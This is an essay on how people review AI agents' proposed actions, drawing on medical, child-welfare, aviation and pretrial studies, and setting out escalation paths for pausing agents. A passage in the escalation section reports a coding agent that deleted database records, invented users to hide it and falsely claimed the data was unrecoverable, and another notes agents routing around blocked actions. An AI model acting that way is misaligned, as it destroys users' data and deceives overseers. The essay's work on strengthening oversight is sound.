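Wrong advice seems most persuasive when it comes with apparent evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI system's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

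The harm, however, was concentrated in decisions where a citation seemed to support the system's wrong answer. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the system had the wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one seemed to. They had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which should limit anchoring, so the reversals probably have another cause, and the citations are an obvious candidate. But the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, and a physician who found the wrong answer convincing for other reasons may have judged its sources more generously.

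This complicates AWS's advice to include the agent's reasoning in each approval request, because the reasoning may lead a reviewer to approve a bad action as well as help them understand a sound one.

A warning about the specific case can help. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained errors in three. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average of three AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers tested the two cues together, so either may account for most of the improvement. A deployer could show reviewers a similar rating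 for each agent action, though the reviewers might then start deferring to the rating.

### Where reviewers do better

Other experiments with agents have found much higher catch rates than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the 34 people who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the agent's overreach, and none of them worked in software. They saw each action described in plain language, and their decisions depended heavily on the action. Thirty let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Nobody had asked for the phone call, but many people would consider it helpful. Excluding the call, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

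What reviewers can see strongly affects what they approve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group was given a different amount of information. In one scenario, a user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient was approved and the file name was unremarkable, but the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows.

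| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

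Most of the improvement came from supplying more facts. The consequence summary added no facts to the log. It did about eight points better than the log, but this may be chance, since the 95% credible interval runs from about 20 points better to four points worse. The better decisions also took about twice as long as those with the short description, which matters when the queue is full. In 31 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, reviewers lacked even basic facts, because the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

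Both experiments contained far more bad actions than a normal queue would. Participants who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. This probably explains much of the difference between the studies' results, though the participants, the tasks and the amount of information also differed.

But rare errors don't always get past people. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%. Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That count probably understates deference, since it leaves out pathologists who followed a wrong prediction but would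 have been wrong anyway. Still, as a share of the AI's errors, it is far lower than the approval rates in the planted-command experiment. One likely reason is that pathologists are trained to diagnose from the tissue itself, so they have more than the AI's output to go on.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A fault in a child-protection tool let researchers study the same question in real work. This earlier evidence is indirect because the tool scores reports but takes no action.

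When someone phones the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. An investigation means the worker has "screened in" the report. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain how it works. The tool draws on county records about the people connected with the report, including past contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services. For each child, one statistical model estimates the probability that the authorities will place the child outside the home. A second model estimates the probability of another report. The tool converts each probability into a score by rank, with each score covering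 a twentieth of the range, so that 20 marks roughly the riskiest 5%. The worker sees the highest score from either model for any child:

displayed score = max(P₁, R₁, P₂, R₂, …)

Here P is a child's placement score and R is the score for another report. If two children had placement scores of 7 and 12 and scores of 9 and 15 for another report, the worker would see 15. If any placement score is 18 or higher, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

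After the launch, the county discovered that the live system had been returning zeros for some of the records the models relied on, so the tool had displayed some wrong scores. Most were close to the correct value, but a few were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

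Workers clearly used the tool. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, they sent 58% for investigation before the launch and 71% after. But they also compensated for many scores that were too low. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with around 30% of the rest. The results of those investigations suggest that they were right. More than half of the investigated reports that had been scored too low led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the others.

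Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all reports that displayed the mandatory label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. Research on automation bias distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Allegheny's staff avoided many omission errors but fewer commission errors. The commission errors are more relevant here, because approving an agent's harmful action is an error of that kind. The setting may partly explain them, however, since workers needed a supervisor's approval to disregard the label, and caution about a child's safety also favours investigating.

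### What made the compensation possible

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several explanations, partly from discussions with county staff, but their data can't test them. The most important is probably that workers had the phone call and direct access to the county's records, neither of which changed when a zero distorted the score. Workers also had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers leave open whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well. More generally, people defer more to an AI's output when they find it harder to check independently, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes in its review of medical education.

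A worker in Allegheny could depart from a wrong score without realising it was wrong, by giving more weight to something alarming in the call. Many permission prompts offer no such second source, because the reviewer sees only the proposed command and perhaps the agent's explanation of it. If an agent has relied on a forged email about a supplier's bank details, its explanation will repeat the forged details. A payments clerk would be closer to the position of Allegheny's staff if the request came with the supplier's earlier invoices and a phone number from the company's own files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* applies the same principle to the log by having a separate recorder compile it from the agent's actions rather than the agent's account of them.

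Workers' freedom to disagree mattered too. Nothing happened until they decided, and for scores below the mandatory threshold they could depart from the tool without asking anyone. An agent's reviewer has similar freedom only if rejecting an action is as easy as approving it and the deadline leaves enough time to read the records.

Each time workers rightly overrode the tool, they protected one family, but the next worker still had the same faulty system. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that they didn't notice it. Similarly, if a clerk rejected an agent's payment and told nobody why, the next reviewer would face the same problem.

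## How rank and management pressure discourage objections

A reviewer who spots a problem may still keep quiet. Suppose a clerk at the invented payments company suspects that the agent is about to send £48,000 to a fraudster. The clerk may approve the payment because the finance director wants it sent today, or because the clerk's manager has to report how often the team rejects the agent's payments and wants a low number. Even if nobody is applying pressure, the clerk may approve it because approving takes one click while rejecting means writing a justification. The company would need a different remedy for each case. For example, keeping the director away from the queue wouldn't help a clerk whose manager wants few rejections.

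Most of the evidence on these pressures is again indirect. It comes from airline cockpits and from workplaces where software scores cases, makes recommendations or issues decisions.

### The personal cost of objecting

A simple rule helps to compare the three pressures. A reviewer objects when

p × B > C

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the action is harmful, B is the value the reviewer places on stopping a harmful action, and C is the burden of objecting on the reviewer, such as an hour of extra work, an awkward conversation or a reputation for being difficult. If B is 10 and C is 1, the reviewer objects whenever the probability of harm is above 10%. If C rises to 5, the threshold rises to 50%. A clerk who sees a 30% chance that a payment is harmful would object in the first case and approve it in the second, despite being equally good at noticing problems in both.

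This can be bad for the company. If the clerk thinks each of 100 payments has a 30% chance of being harmful and the burden of objecting is 5, all 100 go out, including about 30 harmful ones. The company would surely prefer 100 phone calls to suppliers. But the clerk has to make the calls and put up with the complaints, while the company gets most of the benefit.

The rule assumes that someone always acts on an objection. If the probability of that is q, the condition becomes p × q × B > C. With B at 10, C at 1 and q at 0.2, the threshold is again 50%. Ignoring four objections in five therefore discourages a reviewer as much as multiplying C by five. Reviewers don't do this arithmetic, and they may estimate p poorly, but they do seem to respond to all four quantities.

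### First officers and captains

An airliner's captain makes the final decisions, but the first officer, who is second in command, has to monitor the captain and challenge mistakes. This makes the cockpit a natural place to study the authority gradient. The most detailed figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1994) describes a review of 37 accidents and serious incidents involving US airlines between 1978 and 1990. The NTSB had conducted a major investigation of each and had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor.

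The reviewers identified 302 errors. Of these, 70 were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's mistake, and 31 of the 37 accidents involved at least one such failure. First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70.

That last figure is weaker evidence about rank than it looks, because the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents and first officers therefore had most of the monitoring to do. A fairer test would compare first officers monitoring captains with captains monitoring first officers, but the NTSB had too few accidents of the second kind. Captains usually fly about half the time on ordinary flights, so accidents were more common when the first officer was monitoring. We would expect this if first officers are slower to challenge, but captains may also take the controls on harder flights, and the NTSB drew no conclusion from the pattern.

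The types of error that went unchallenged are more informative. The table below shows the four types with the most unchallenged errors, with shares calculated from the counts for each type in the full study, NTSB (1994).

| Type of error | Errors made | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness, such as flying to the wrong altitude | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing an unstable approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
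| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedural, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |

A skipped checklist is hard to dispute, but whether to continue an approach is a matter of judgement. The NTSB similarly notes that a first officer can easily point out that the transponder, which identifies the aircraft to radar, is off, but that telling a captain to abandon a landing is harder because the captain may take it as a challenge to their authority. Likewise, under the simple rule, if speaking up has a benefit of 10 and a downside of 5, a first officer who is 95% sure of a mistake will mention it, but one who is 40% sure won't.

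However, errors of judgement are also harder to notice. The NTSB could not tell from the records whether a crew member had missed a mistake or had seen it and said nothing. The 70 failures therefore mix failures to notice a problem with failures to speak up, which the formula for stopping a harmful action treats separately. The fuel case is one of the few that seem to be failures to speak up. The captain had not worked out whether the remaining fuel would last to the airport, and the first officer was concerned but did not say so in time.

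Of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors, 20 were omissions, in which the captain failed to take a necessary action. The NTSB suggests that omissions are hard to challenge because there is no particular moment when a challenge is clearly needed. The first officer can always wait a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will act. An AI agent's reviewer could face a similar difficulty. If an agent keeps emailing customers after a fault has appeared in their records, each email looks much like the last, and there may be no obvious point at which to intervene.

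These figures don't measure how often first officers speak up, because the sample consists of accidents. A flight on which the first officer objected and the captain listened probably landed safely and never came to the NTSB's attention. The study does establish that silence mattered when accidents happened. The NTSB identified 53 of the 70 unchallenged errors as causes of the accident and another 12 as contributing factors. In 19 of the 37 accidents, a failure to challenge followed the last error that the agency considered a cause, often when the crew had its last chance to avoid the accident.

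Inexperience may explain some of the silence. Of the first officers for whom the NTSB had data, 53% were in their first year in the position. In 11 of 15 accidents with the relevant records, the captain and first officer were on their first day of duty together. We would need comparable figures for ordinary flights to know whether these proportions are unusual. But newcomers have less reason to trust their own judgement (a lower p) and more to fear from annoying a superior (a higher C), so inexperience and low rank probably reinforce each other.

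Since the 1980s, airlines have increasingly taught crews to question one another, as part of a wider programme called crew resource management, but the problem has not disappeared. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, analysed major airlines' accidents from 1983 to 1995 and found about 15 in which pilots had not followed these principles properly. In one, the 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, the captain gave the first officer an incorrect order after the wind suddenly changed. The first officer did not question it, and 37 people died. Rank may have mattered, but the sudden change also left little time to object. More recently, Perkins analysed data from 1,600 experienced pilots at a US airline for a doctoral dissertation. Experienced pilots evidently still hold back, since Perkins found that training in interpersonal skills plays an important part in reducing "self-silencing".

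### Hints instead of objections

Rank can also make an objection vague. Analyses of simulated flights found that captains spoke more directly to first officers than first officers did to captains, and that both became more direct in emergencies (cited in Fischer and Orasanu, 1999). Under the rule, an emergency increases B, the benefit of stopping a mistake. If B rises from 10 to 50 while C stays at 5, the threshold falls from 50% to 10%.

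Researchers who studied these corrections reported in a reply to a columnist in the Los Angeles Times (1999) that US co-pilots most often first reacted to a colleague's error with a hint, doing so 38% of the time. Their example is "You are 15 knots too slow", which states a problem and leaves the listener to work out what to do. Co-pilots also used other strategies, including commands, and some may have become blunter when a hint didn't work.

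First officers tended to soften even their commands. In *Variation in Crew Communication*, Fischer found that they embedded 83% of their commands in longer constructions, typically with a reason attached. Adding a reason needn't weaken a command. "Climb now, we're below the minimum altitude" is more polite than "climb now" and also more informative. A hint is riskier, because a busy captain may hear a remark about the airspeed without recognising it as a request.

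The same could easily happen with an agent. Suppose the clerk writes to the finance director, "the supplier's bank details changed yesterday". The clerk means that the payment should wait but hasn't said so, and the director may read the message as routine information. The message isn't yet an objection, so a log of objections would probably leave it out. Some organisations teach junior staff set phrases for these situations. A reject button avoids part of the problem, because a click is equally direct whoever wants the payment. But if the director can restore the payment, the clerk soon has to defend the decision in words.

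### Targets for agreeing with the system

A manager can discourage objections without taking an interest in any particular case. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) examines this among hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had used the county's risk score for about five years. The researchers observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors for around 37.5 hours. A screener recommends whether the county should investigate a report, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

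At monthly meetings, an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the tool's "mandatory" label. Staff had attended these meetings or heard about them. Nobody knew whether there was an acceptable rate, but staff felt they had overridden the label too often in some months. Some screeners and supervisors said they occasionally agreed with the score against their best judgement. One supervisor recalled screeners asking whether they really had to assign a high-scoring case when they saw no safety concern. The supervisor would help them think it through, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

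Kawakami and colleagues describe what staff believed, and don't report a fixed limit on overrides or a punishment for exceeding one. Staff seem to have felt pressure without either. Once they knew that someone was counting overrides, they had to guess how many were too many, and the safest guess was a low one. A published limit might have discouraged them less, because they would have known when they were within it.

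Overriding also took extra work because staff had to write out their reasons, which the tool's designers intended to prompt reflection. Staff found the task tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some of the replies they did receive read like explanations of why the score had been right, and a few people stopped giving feedback. The written explanation increased the effort of overriding (C), and the replies lowered the perceived chance that feedback would change anything (q). Staff believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

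The pressure also affected cases where the rules let staff decide. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score. The score was below the mandatory range, but the screener explained, "I have to recommend it." People may therefore underestimate how often they give in to such pressure, which is a problem for any study that relies on self-reports.

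Rank and the target could also discourage objections together. One screener suspected that supervisors who rejected a screener's recommendation and sided with the score did so to stay in line with the administration. If so, a screener who objected had to overcome both the supervisor's authority and the supervisor's own worries about the figures.

Supervisors also faced pressure in the other direction from caseworkers, who carry out the investigations and complained when they were sent cases that didn't seem to need one. Caseworkers couldn't see the score, so a supervisor who had followed it had trouble explaining the decision. The researchers watched one supervisor close a case with a middling score of 13, partly to spare the caseworkers. A screener estimated that following the tool every time would require at least 50% more caseworkers.

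These interviews complicate the encouraging finding by De-Arteaga and colleagues that staff in the same office had compensated for many of the tool's wrong scores. Both accounts may be right, since De-Arteaga and colleagues used records that ended in 2017, and staff may have felt freer to disagree with the tool then. Or staff may have given way only in borderline cases, which would barely affect the totals. The later fieldwork by Kawakami and colleagues is too small to settle this, because they saw only seven calls that led to a recommendation with the tool and 14 decisions by supervisors. The county's monthly override rates since 2017 would be more helpful.

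It also matters which action the pressure favors. In Allegheny, staff who gave way to the mandatory label investigated a family, which they could defend as caution. A clerk who gives way to a payment agent releases the money. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, "the system proposed it" is a weaker excuse than caution, so the clerk may resist harder, or may resist less if they expect the agent's owner to take the blame.

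### What a formal limit does

Virginia's state guidelines limit how often pretrial officers should override a risk tool's recommendation. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work with risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Most were pretrial officers or their supervisors, though the Virginia group also included 16 public defenders and a judge. A pretrial officer usually interviews the defendant in jail, calculates a score and sends the court a recommendation to release or detain. Officers may override the tool's recommendation if they explain why in writing, but under the guidelines they should do so in no more than 15% of cases.

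One officer overrode the tool so often that the state questioned him about it. He was never punished, but he understood that his compliance rate was "reviewed from time to time". Another officer opposed overrides in principle, because the tool gives its best results when staff apply it as designed. A low override rate may therefore reflect belief in the tool as well as fear.

A fixed limit on corrections does the most harm when the system makes the most mistakes. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and an officer can recognise every bad one. If five are bad, a limit of 15 corrections makes no difference. If a data fault makes 25 bad, the officer can formally correct only 15 and has to leave the other ten. A company that set a similar target for its agent's reviewers would be discouraging them from objecting just when a faulty update had made the agent unreliable.

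Virginia's officers also found ways around the limit. They could write a comment about a defendant's circumstances, which could influence the judge without counting as an override. Some of the tool's inputs also required judgement, such as whether casual work counts as employment. One officer told Riley that when a defendant was close to the threshold, he changed these entries to see if the recommendation would differ, and sometimes kept the new entries if he thought they were legitimate.

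So a target can hide disagreement without removing it. The override rate falls, managers conclude that staff trust the tool, and nobody collects the cases that would reveal its faults. A payments clerk might similarly send a suspicious request back as "incomplete", which stops the payment but leaves no record that the agent got it wrong. Riley doesn't estimate how many officers used these workarounds, and people who bend the rules may be reluctant to admit it, so the practice could be rare or common.

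Fear of blame sometimes made officers override more. One said he always recommended against releasing people charged with rape, whatever the tool advised, in case a defendant reoffended and he was blamed. He preferred to leave the decision to the judge. In the simple rule, C covers only the downside of objecting, but going along with the system can have a personal downside too. If that is the greater downside, the reviewer will object even when the evidence is weak. This officer was responding to how the charge would look as well as to the risk, so his overrides were not obviously better than staying silent. An organisation that punishes reviewers for every harmful action they let through could expect many more objections, including a lot of poor ones.

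### When the recommendation is the default

Objecting can have disadvantages for a reviewer even without pressure from a superior or a target. The recruiting director whose team expected reasons only for departing from the software would find a bad hire easier to explain if the software had approved the candidate.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this effect mathematically. Its examples are judges and doctors who receive a recommendation and then choose between a safe and a risky option. For someone reviewing an agent's action, stopping it is the safe option and allowing it is the risky one, so an agent that proposes an action is in effect recommending the risky option.

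Let a be the cost of stopping a harmless action and b the cost of allowing a harmful one. Allowing an action with probability p of harm has an expected cost of p × b, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a. The reviewer should stop the action when the first is larger, which works out as

p > a / (a + b)

With a = 1 and b = 9, the threshold is 10%. McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost for going against the recommendation. In their main version, the person pays this cost, d, only if the departure turns out to be a mistake. In a simpler variant, the person pays it for every departure:

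- only when wrong: p > (a + d) / (a + b + d)
- every time: p > (a + d) / (a + b)

The second version is the simple rule with B = a + b and C = a + d, so raising C from 1 to 5 is equivalent to adding an extra penalty of 4 to every objection.

| Extra personal cost (d) | Threshold if paid for every objection | Threshold if paid only for mistaken objections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 36% |
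| 9 | Never objects | 53% |
| 20 | Never objects | 70% |

Reviewers who are penalized only for mistaken objections will still object when they are certain, however severe the penalty, but those who are penalized for every objection may knowingly let a harmful action through. A compulsory written justification penalizes every objection, because the clerk has to write it whether or not the suspicion was right. Criticism for holding up a legitimate payment is closer to a penalty for mistakes alone. If the model is right, a company worried that reviewers are staying silent should start by reducing the penalties that apply to every objection, even though they may look like harmless paperwork.

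An extra cost can also be purely psychological. McLaughlin and Spiess derive it from prospect theory, a well-established account of risky choices in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation becomes the reference point, a mistake made by departing from it feels worse than the same mistake made by following it. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the extra cost of a mistaken objection equals a, and the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 18%. The higher personal costs in the table raise it much more.

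The model also predicts that the pressure matters most when the reviewer is unsure. A person who knows the right answer doesn't expect to make a mistake, so a penalty for mistakes has no effect on them. This fits the NTSB's figures, in which errors of judgement went unchallenged far more often than skipped procedures. But the figures would show the same pattern if errors of judgement were harder to notice.

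People who follow a recommendation too closely waste knowledge that the system lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the organisation's losses grow as people stand to lose more by departing from a recommendation, and that in some cases the organisation would do better to give none. They suggest withholding the recommendation when the algorithm is unsure, so that people have to use their own knowledge. A payment agent could similarly show the clerk the supplier's old and new bank accounts and ask which is correct, instead of presenting a completed payment with an approve button. The model does not establish how much this would help. It is theoretical and assumes that people interpret recommendations correctly and judge probabilities well, which the trials of doctors who saw wrong advice give reason to doubt.

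### Accountability without authority

Workers may also want to object but have little power to change the outcome. The five finance workers in Lee and colleagues' study had to explain software's loan decisions to customers. Two of them, both branch managers, described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed medical costs or natural disasters, which the managers thought the system had failed to take into account. Although they had authority over their branch's staff, the managers had few ways to record these exceptions or change the results.

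A loan officer in the same study had two customers who were friends and whose circumstances were very similar. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only apologise. For such workers, q in the rule is close to zero, so they have little reason to object even when they are certain the system is wrong. They may complain to colleagues or customers, but an organisation that looks only at formal objections would see almost none and could wrongly conclude that its workers are satisfied with the system.

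The six clinicians in the study, by contrast, made the final decision and answered for it. Their software suggested diagnoses or flagged possible problems on scans, and judging its output and overriding it where necessary was an ordinary part of their job. Whether people have to follow a recommendation therefore depends at least partly on what their colleagues and managers expect.

An important weakness of the comparison, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that almost all the workers who kept their authority were in healthcare, while those who lost it were in finance or management. Doctors have long training, professional standards and legal duties that bank staff don't, and these may matter more than how an employer sets up its software. The study shows that these arrangements exist, but 16 participants are too few to show how common they are.

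The position of someone reviewing an agent's actions depends largely on what the reject button does. If it only flags a payment that still goes out at five o'clock, the clerk reviewing it is in much the same position as the branch managers.

### Do people obey machines as they obey superiors?

The workplace interviews suggest that reviewers mostly don't treat an agent as a kind of boss, and that a system's authority comes largely from the people behind it. Treating the agent itself as a boss would be a further problem.

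Two workers in Lee and colleagues' study were crew members at chain businesses where software assigned their work. One compared the software to a new manager but added that a person came in once a week to check that staff were following it. The other said that after such checks, staff followed the system for a while and then went back to working as they preferred. This suggests that the software alone wasn't enough to make staff comply. A supply chain analyst also complained that some colleagues ignored the system's output altogether, even though this disrupted everyone else's work.

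The public-sector interviews give similar evidence. In Allegheny, Kawakami and colleagues found that staff often agreed with the score because of pressure from the organisation, and some of those who felt the pressure didn't trust the tool. The Virginia officer who wouldn't recommend releasing people charged with rape was worried about what would happen to him if the defendant reoffended, not about "overriding a computer".

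This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a small number of people, most of whom were describing their own behaviour. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive the same questionable instruction from either a human superior or an AI system, with the same consequences for refusing. It would also need to separate obedience from belief. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial followed wrong suggestions although they were free to ignore them, presumably because many of them found the suggestions convincing. A reviewer who believes the agent is right has nothing to object to, so obedience matters only when the reviewer thinks the agent is wrong.

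If a system's authority does come from people, the same agent could be easy to refuse in one department and hard in another. A clerk who rejects a payment from an agent that a colleague set up is correcting software, but the same rejection would also contradict the finance director if the director had chosen the agent and praised it at the last staff meeting.

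## Setting up a path for escalating an objection

A reviewer who would have to contradict the finance director needs another way to raise a doubt. An escalation path sets out in advance what happens to the agent, who decides and how long they have, so the reviewer doesn't have to argue about this with someone senior as a deadline approaches.

Suppose that at 17:50 an agent asks to delete a customer database, which it describes as an unused copy. The junior reviewer on duty doubts that it is unused, but the manager wants the job finished by 18:00. A good escalation path should keep the database in place until someone who knows the database can check, even if the reviewer can't prove in ten minutes that it is in use.

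The steps, in order, are to pause the agent, preserve its state, say what is wrong and what should happen, name who decides, set a deadline, state what happens if nobody replies, and record who may resume. Sato's *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sets detailed technical rules for most of these steps. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual's work in progress, not an adopted standard, and the current version expires on 5 March 2027. An earlier version was published without the text of several core sections, including the one on timeouts. The draft is still useful here because writing detailed rules required a definite choice at almost every step.

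### Pausing the agent and preserving its state

A reviewer can hold one action, pause the whole agent or shut it down. Holding one action disrupts the least work, but agents tend to look for another way to do what was blocked. An agent that can't delete a database might empty its tables instead. Pausing the whole agent prevents this. In Sato's draft, a controller outside the agent enforces the pause by rejecting every action that would change anything until a person decides. The agent can still read data and make plans.

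Shutting the agent down gives the strongest protection against further harm, but it may leave a job half done, with records removed from one system and not yet added to the next. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends graduated controls, from slowing an agent down to pausing it, isolating it and finally shutting it down. A pause is usually the best choice for a reviewer who has a doubt but no proof, because it is easy to reverse if the doubt turns out to be wrong.

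The next step is to save the evidence before anyone restarts the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends storing the full context of the decision, including the agent's data sources, before the software notifies a reviewer. The main alternative is to save a copy of the affected system along with this log. The log is quick to save and shows what happened, but only a copy lets someone restore what the agent changed. Copying takes time and duplicates personal data, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

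Asking the agent is not a reliable way to find out what happened. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how a coding agent made by Replit deleted 1,206 executives' records from an investor's database and invented 4,000 users to hide the damage. The agent falsely told the investor that the data could not be recovered. Someone who believed this might not have tried to restore the data.

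### Stating the objection and naming who decides

Reviewers who object should explain what is wrong and what they want to happen instead. A bare "reject" is fastest, but the people who receive it can't tell what would resolve the problem. A short message such as "someone used this database today, please keep it until its owner confirms that we can delete it" takes a minute longer and gives whoever decides something to check. Objections made on a form with fixed choices are easier to count, but the choices may not fit the problem. Huang points out that a record might contain 47 approvals without showing what they lead to, so the form should also let a reviewer object to the agent's whole plan.

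Sato's draft lets the decider approve the action, approve it with conditions, redirect the agent to a different action, end the session, ask for more time or, if the agent has run out of resources, pay for more. Redirecting is a good addition, because "archive the database instead" may satisfy both the reviewer and the manager. But the decider can give an ordinary "no" only for certain confirmations before an action, and the draft leaves open whether "no" should be a decision type at all.

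The draft also makes stopping an agent harder than approving its actions. Anyone who ends a session has to give written reasons, including a safety basis, while most approvals need no explanation. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a penalty like this on every objection can lead people to knowingly let harmful actions through. The draft does require written reasons for approving its most sensitive class of actions. A company could extend that rule to all irreversible actions and let reviewers pause an agent with one click and explain afterwards.

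The person who decides on an objection could be the reviewer's manager, the owner of the affected data or system, or a specialist on call. The manager is easy to find and knows the team's priorities, but may also have set the deadline. The owner knows what the data or system is for and would suffer from its loss, but may be off work. The specialist is available and has no stake in the deadline, but needs time to understand the case. A sensible order is to ask the owner first, then the specialist. The manager should supply information but shouldn't decide whether their own deadline justifies the risk.

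In Sato's draft, the company lists beforehand who an objection goes to, and in what order, and the software accepts decisions only from people on the list. This limits what rank can do, since a director who isn't on the list can't release the agent, and even one who is can't authorise an action that company policy forbids.

### Deadlines, silence and restarting the agent

A short deadline limits the disruption from a pause but makes the decider more likely to guess. The draft's minimum of 60 seconds is barely enough to read a request, and too short to find out who uses a database. A longer deadline allows a proper check, but delays add up because the draft gives each person on the list a separate allowance and lets each extend it once, by up to its original length. With three people and ten minutes each, the agent could stay paused for about 30 minutes if nobody answered, or an hour if each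 person asked for a full extension and then failed to decide. A company that can't tolerate an hour's pause should use a shorter list or shorter allowances.

The people making the decisions can tire too. In one of the draft's examples, a person has granted 40 approvals and now spends less than three seconds on each, down from 45 seconds. The software then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes. This would work only if someone else were available to take over.

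If nobody replies, the software can pass the request to the next person, leave the agent paused, end the session or approve the action automatically. Automatic approval keeps work moving and may be reasonable for small, reversible actions. For serious actions, it would let a manager who wanted the database deleted get that result by ignoring the message. Sato's draft prohibits automatic approval for high-value actions and keeps the agent paused by default if nobody on the list answers. AWS likewise recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or to management, and normally blocking the action if no one answers in time.

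Blocking an agent's action isn't always safe, however. If the agent is in the middle of shutting out an intruder, a pause could let the intruder back in. The company has to choose a different fallback for such work in advance, such as keeping existing restrictions on the intruder in place while preventing the agent from adding new ones.

The last decision is who may restart the agent. If only the reviewer who paused it can do so, someone has to address their doubt, but the reviewer may have finished for the day, and a manager can pressure them. Letting anyone on the team restart it makes the pause almost meaningless. The best choice is probably the person who decided the case, who should put their name on the record and inform the reviewer. Their approval should cover only the exact action they examined. If several hours have passed, the agent should submit a new request, because the database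 may have gained new users since then.

### Who may stop an agent

In Sato's draft, software starts every escalation, for example because a policy requires approval or because the agent reports that it is unsure. None of the ten standard triggers covers a reviewer noticing a problem, so a company has to decide separately what a person may do when they see something wrong while watching an agent work.

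An organization can give every reviewer the authority to stop the agent, or it can have reviewers report doubts to a supervisor, who decides whether to stop it. In the second case, the agent keeps working until the supervisor decides. The supervisor may know things the reviewer doesn't and may prevent needless stoppages. But the agent will be stopped in time only if the reviewer is willing to ask and the supervisor is available, agrees and acts quickly.

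A rough calculation shows when each rule is better. Suppose that 10% of objections are right, that a harmful action costs £50,000 and that a needless pause costs £500. Let s be the share of justified objections on which the supervisor stops the agent in time, and assume that the supervisor never orders a needless pause. The expected losses per objection are

- stop authority for every reviewer: 0.9 × £500 = £450
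- supervisor decides first: 0.1 × (1 − s) × £50,000 = £5,000 × (1 − s)

The two are equal when s is 91%. A supervisor who is in meetings for an hour a day would probably fall short of that. If a harmful action cost only £5,000, the supervisor would need to succeed in 10% of justified cases, so asking first would usually be better. The calculation leaves out the doubts that reviewers never mention because they would have to persuade a supervisor. Including them would strengthen the case for stop authority.

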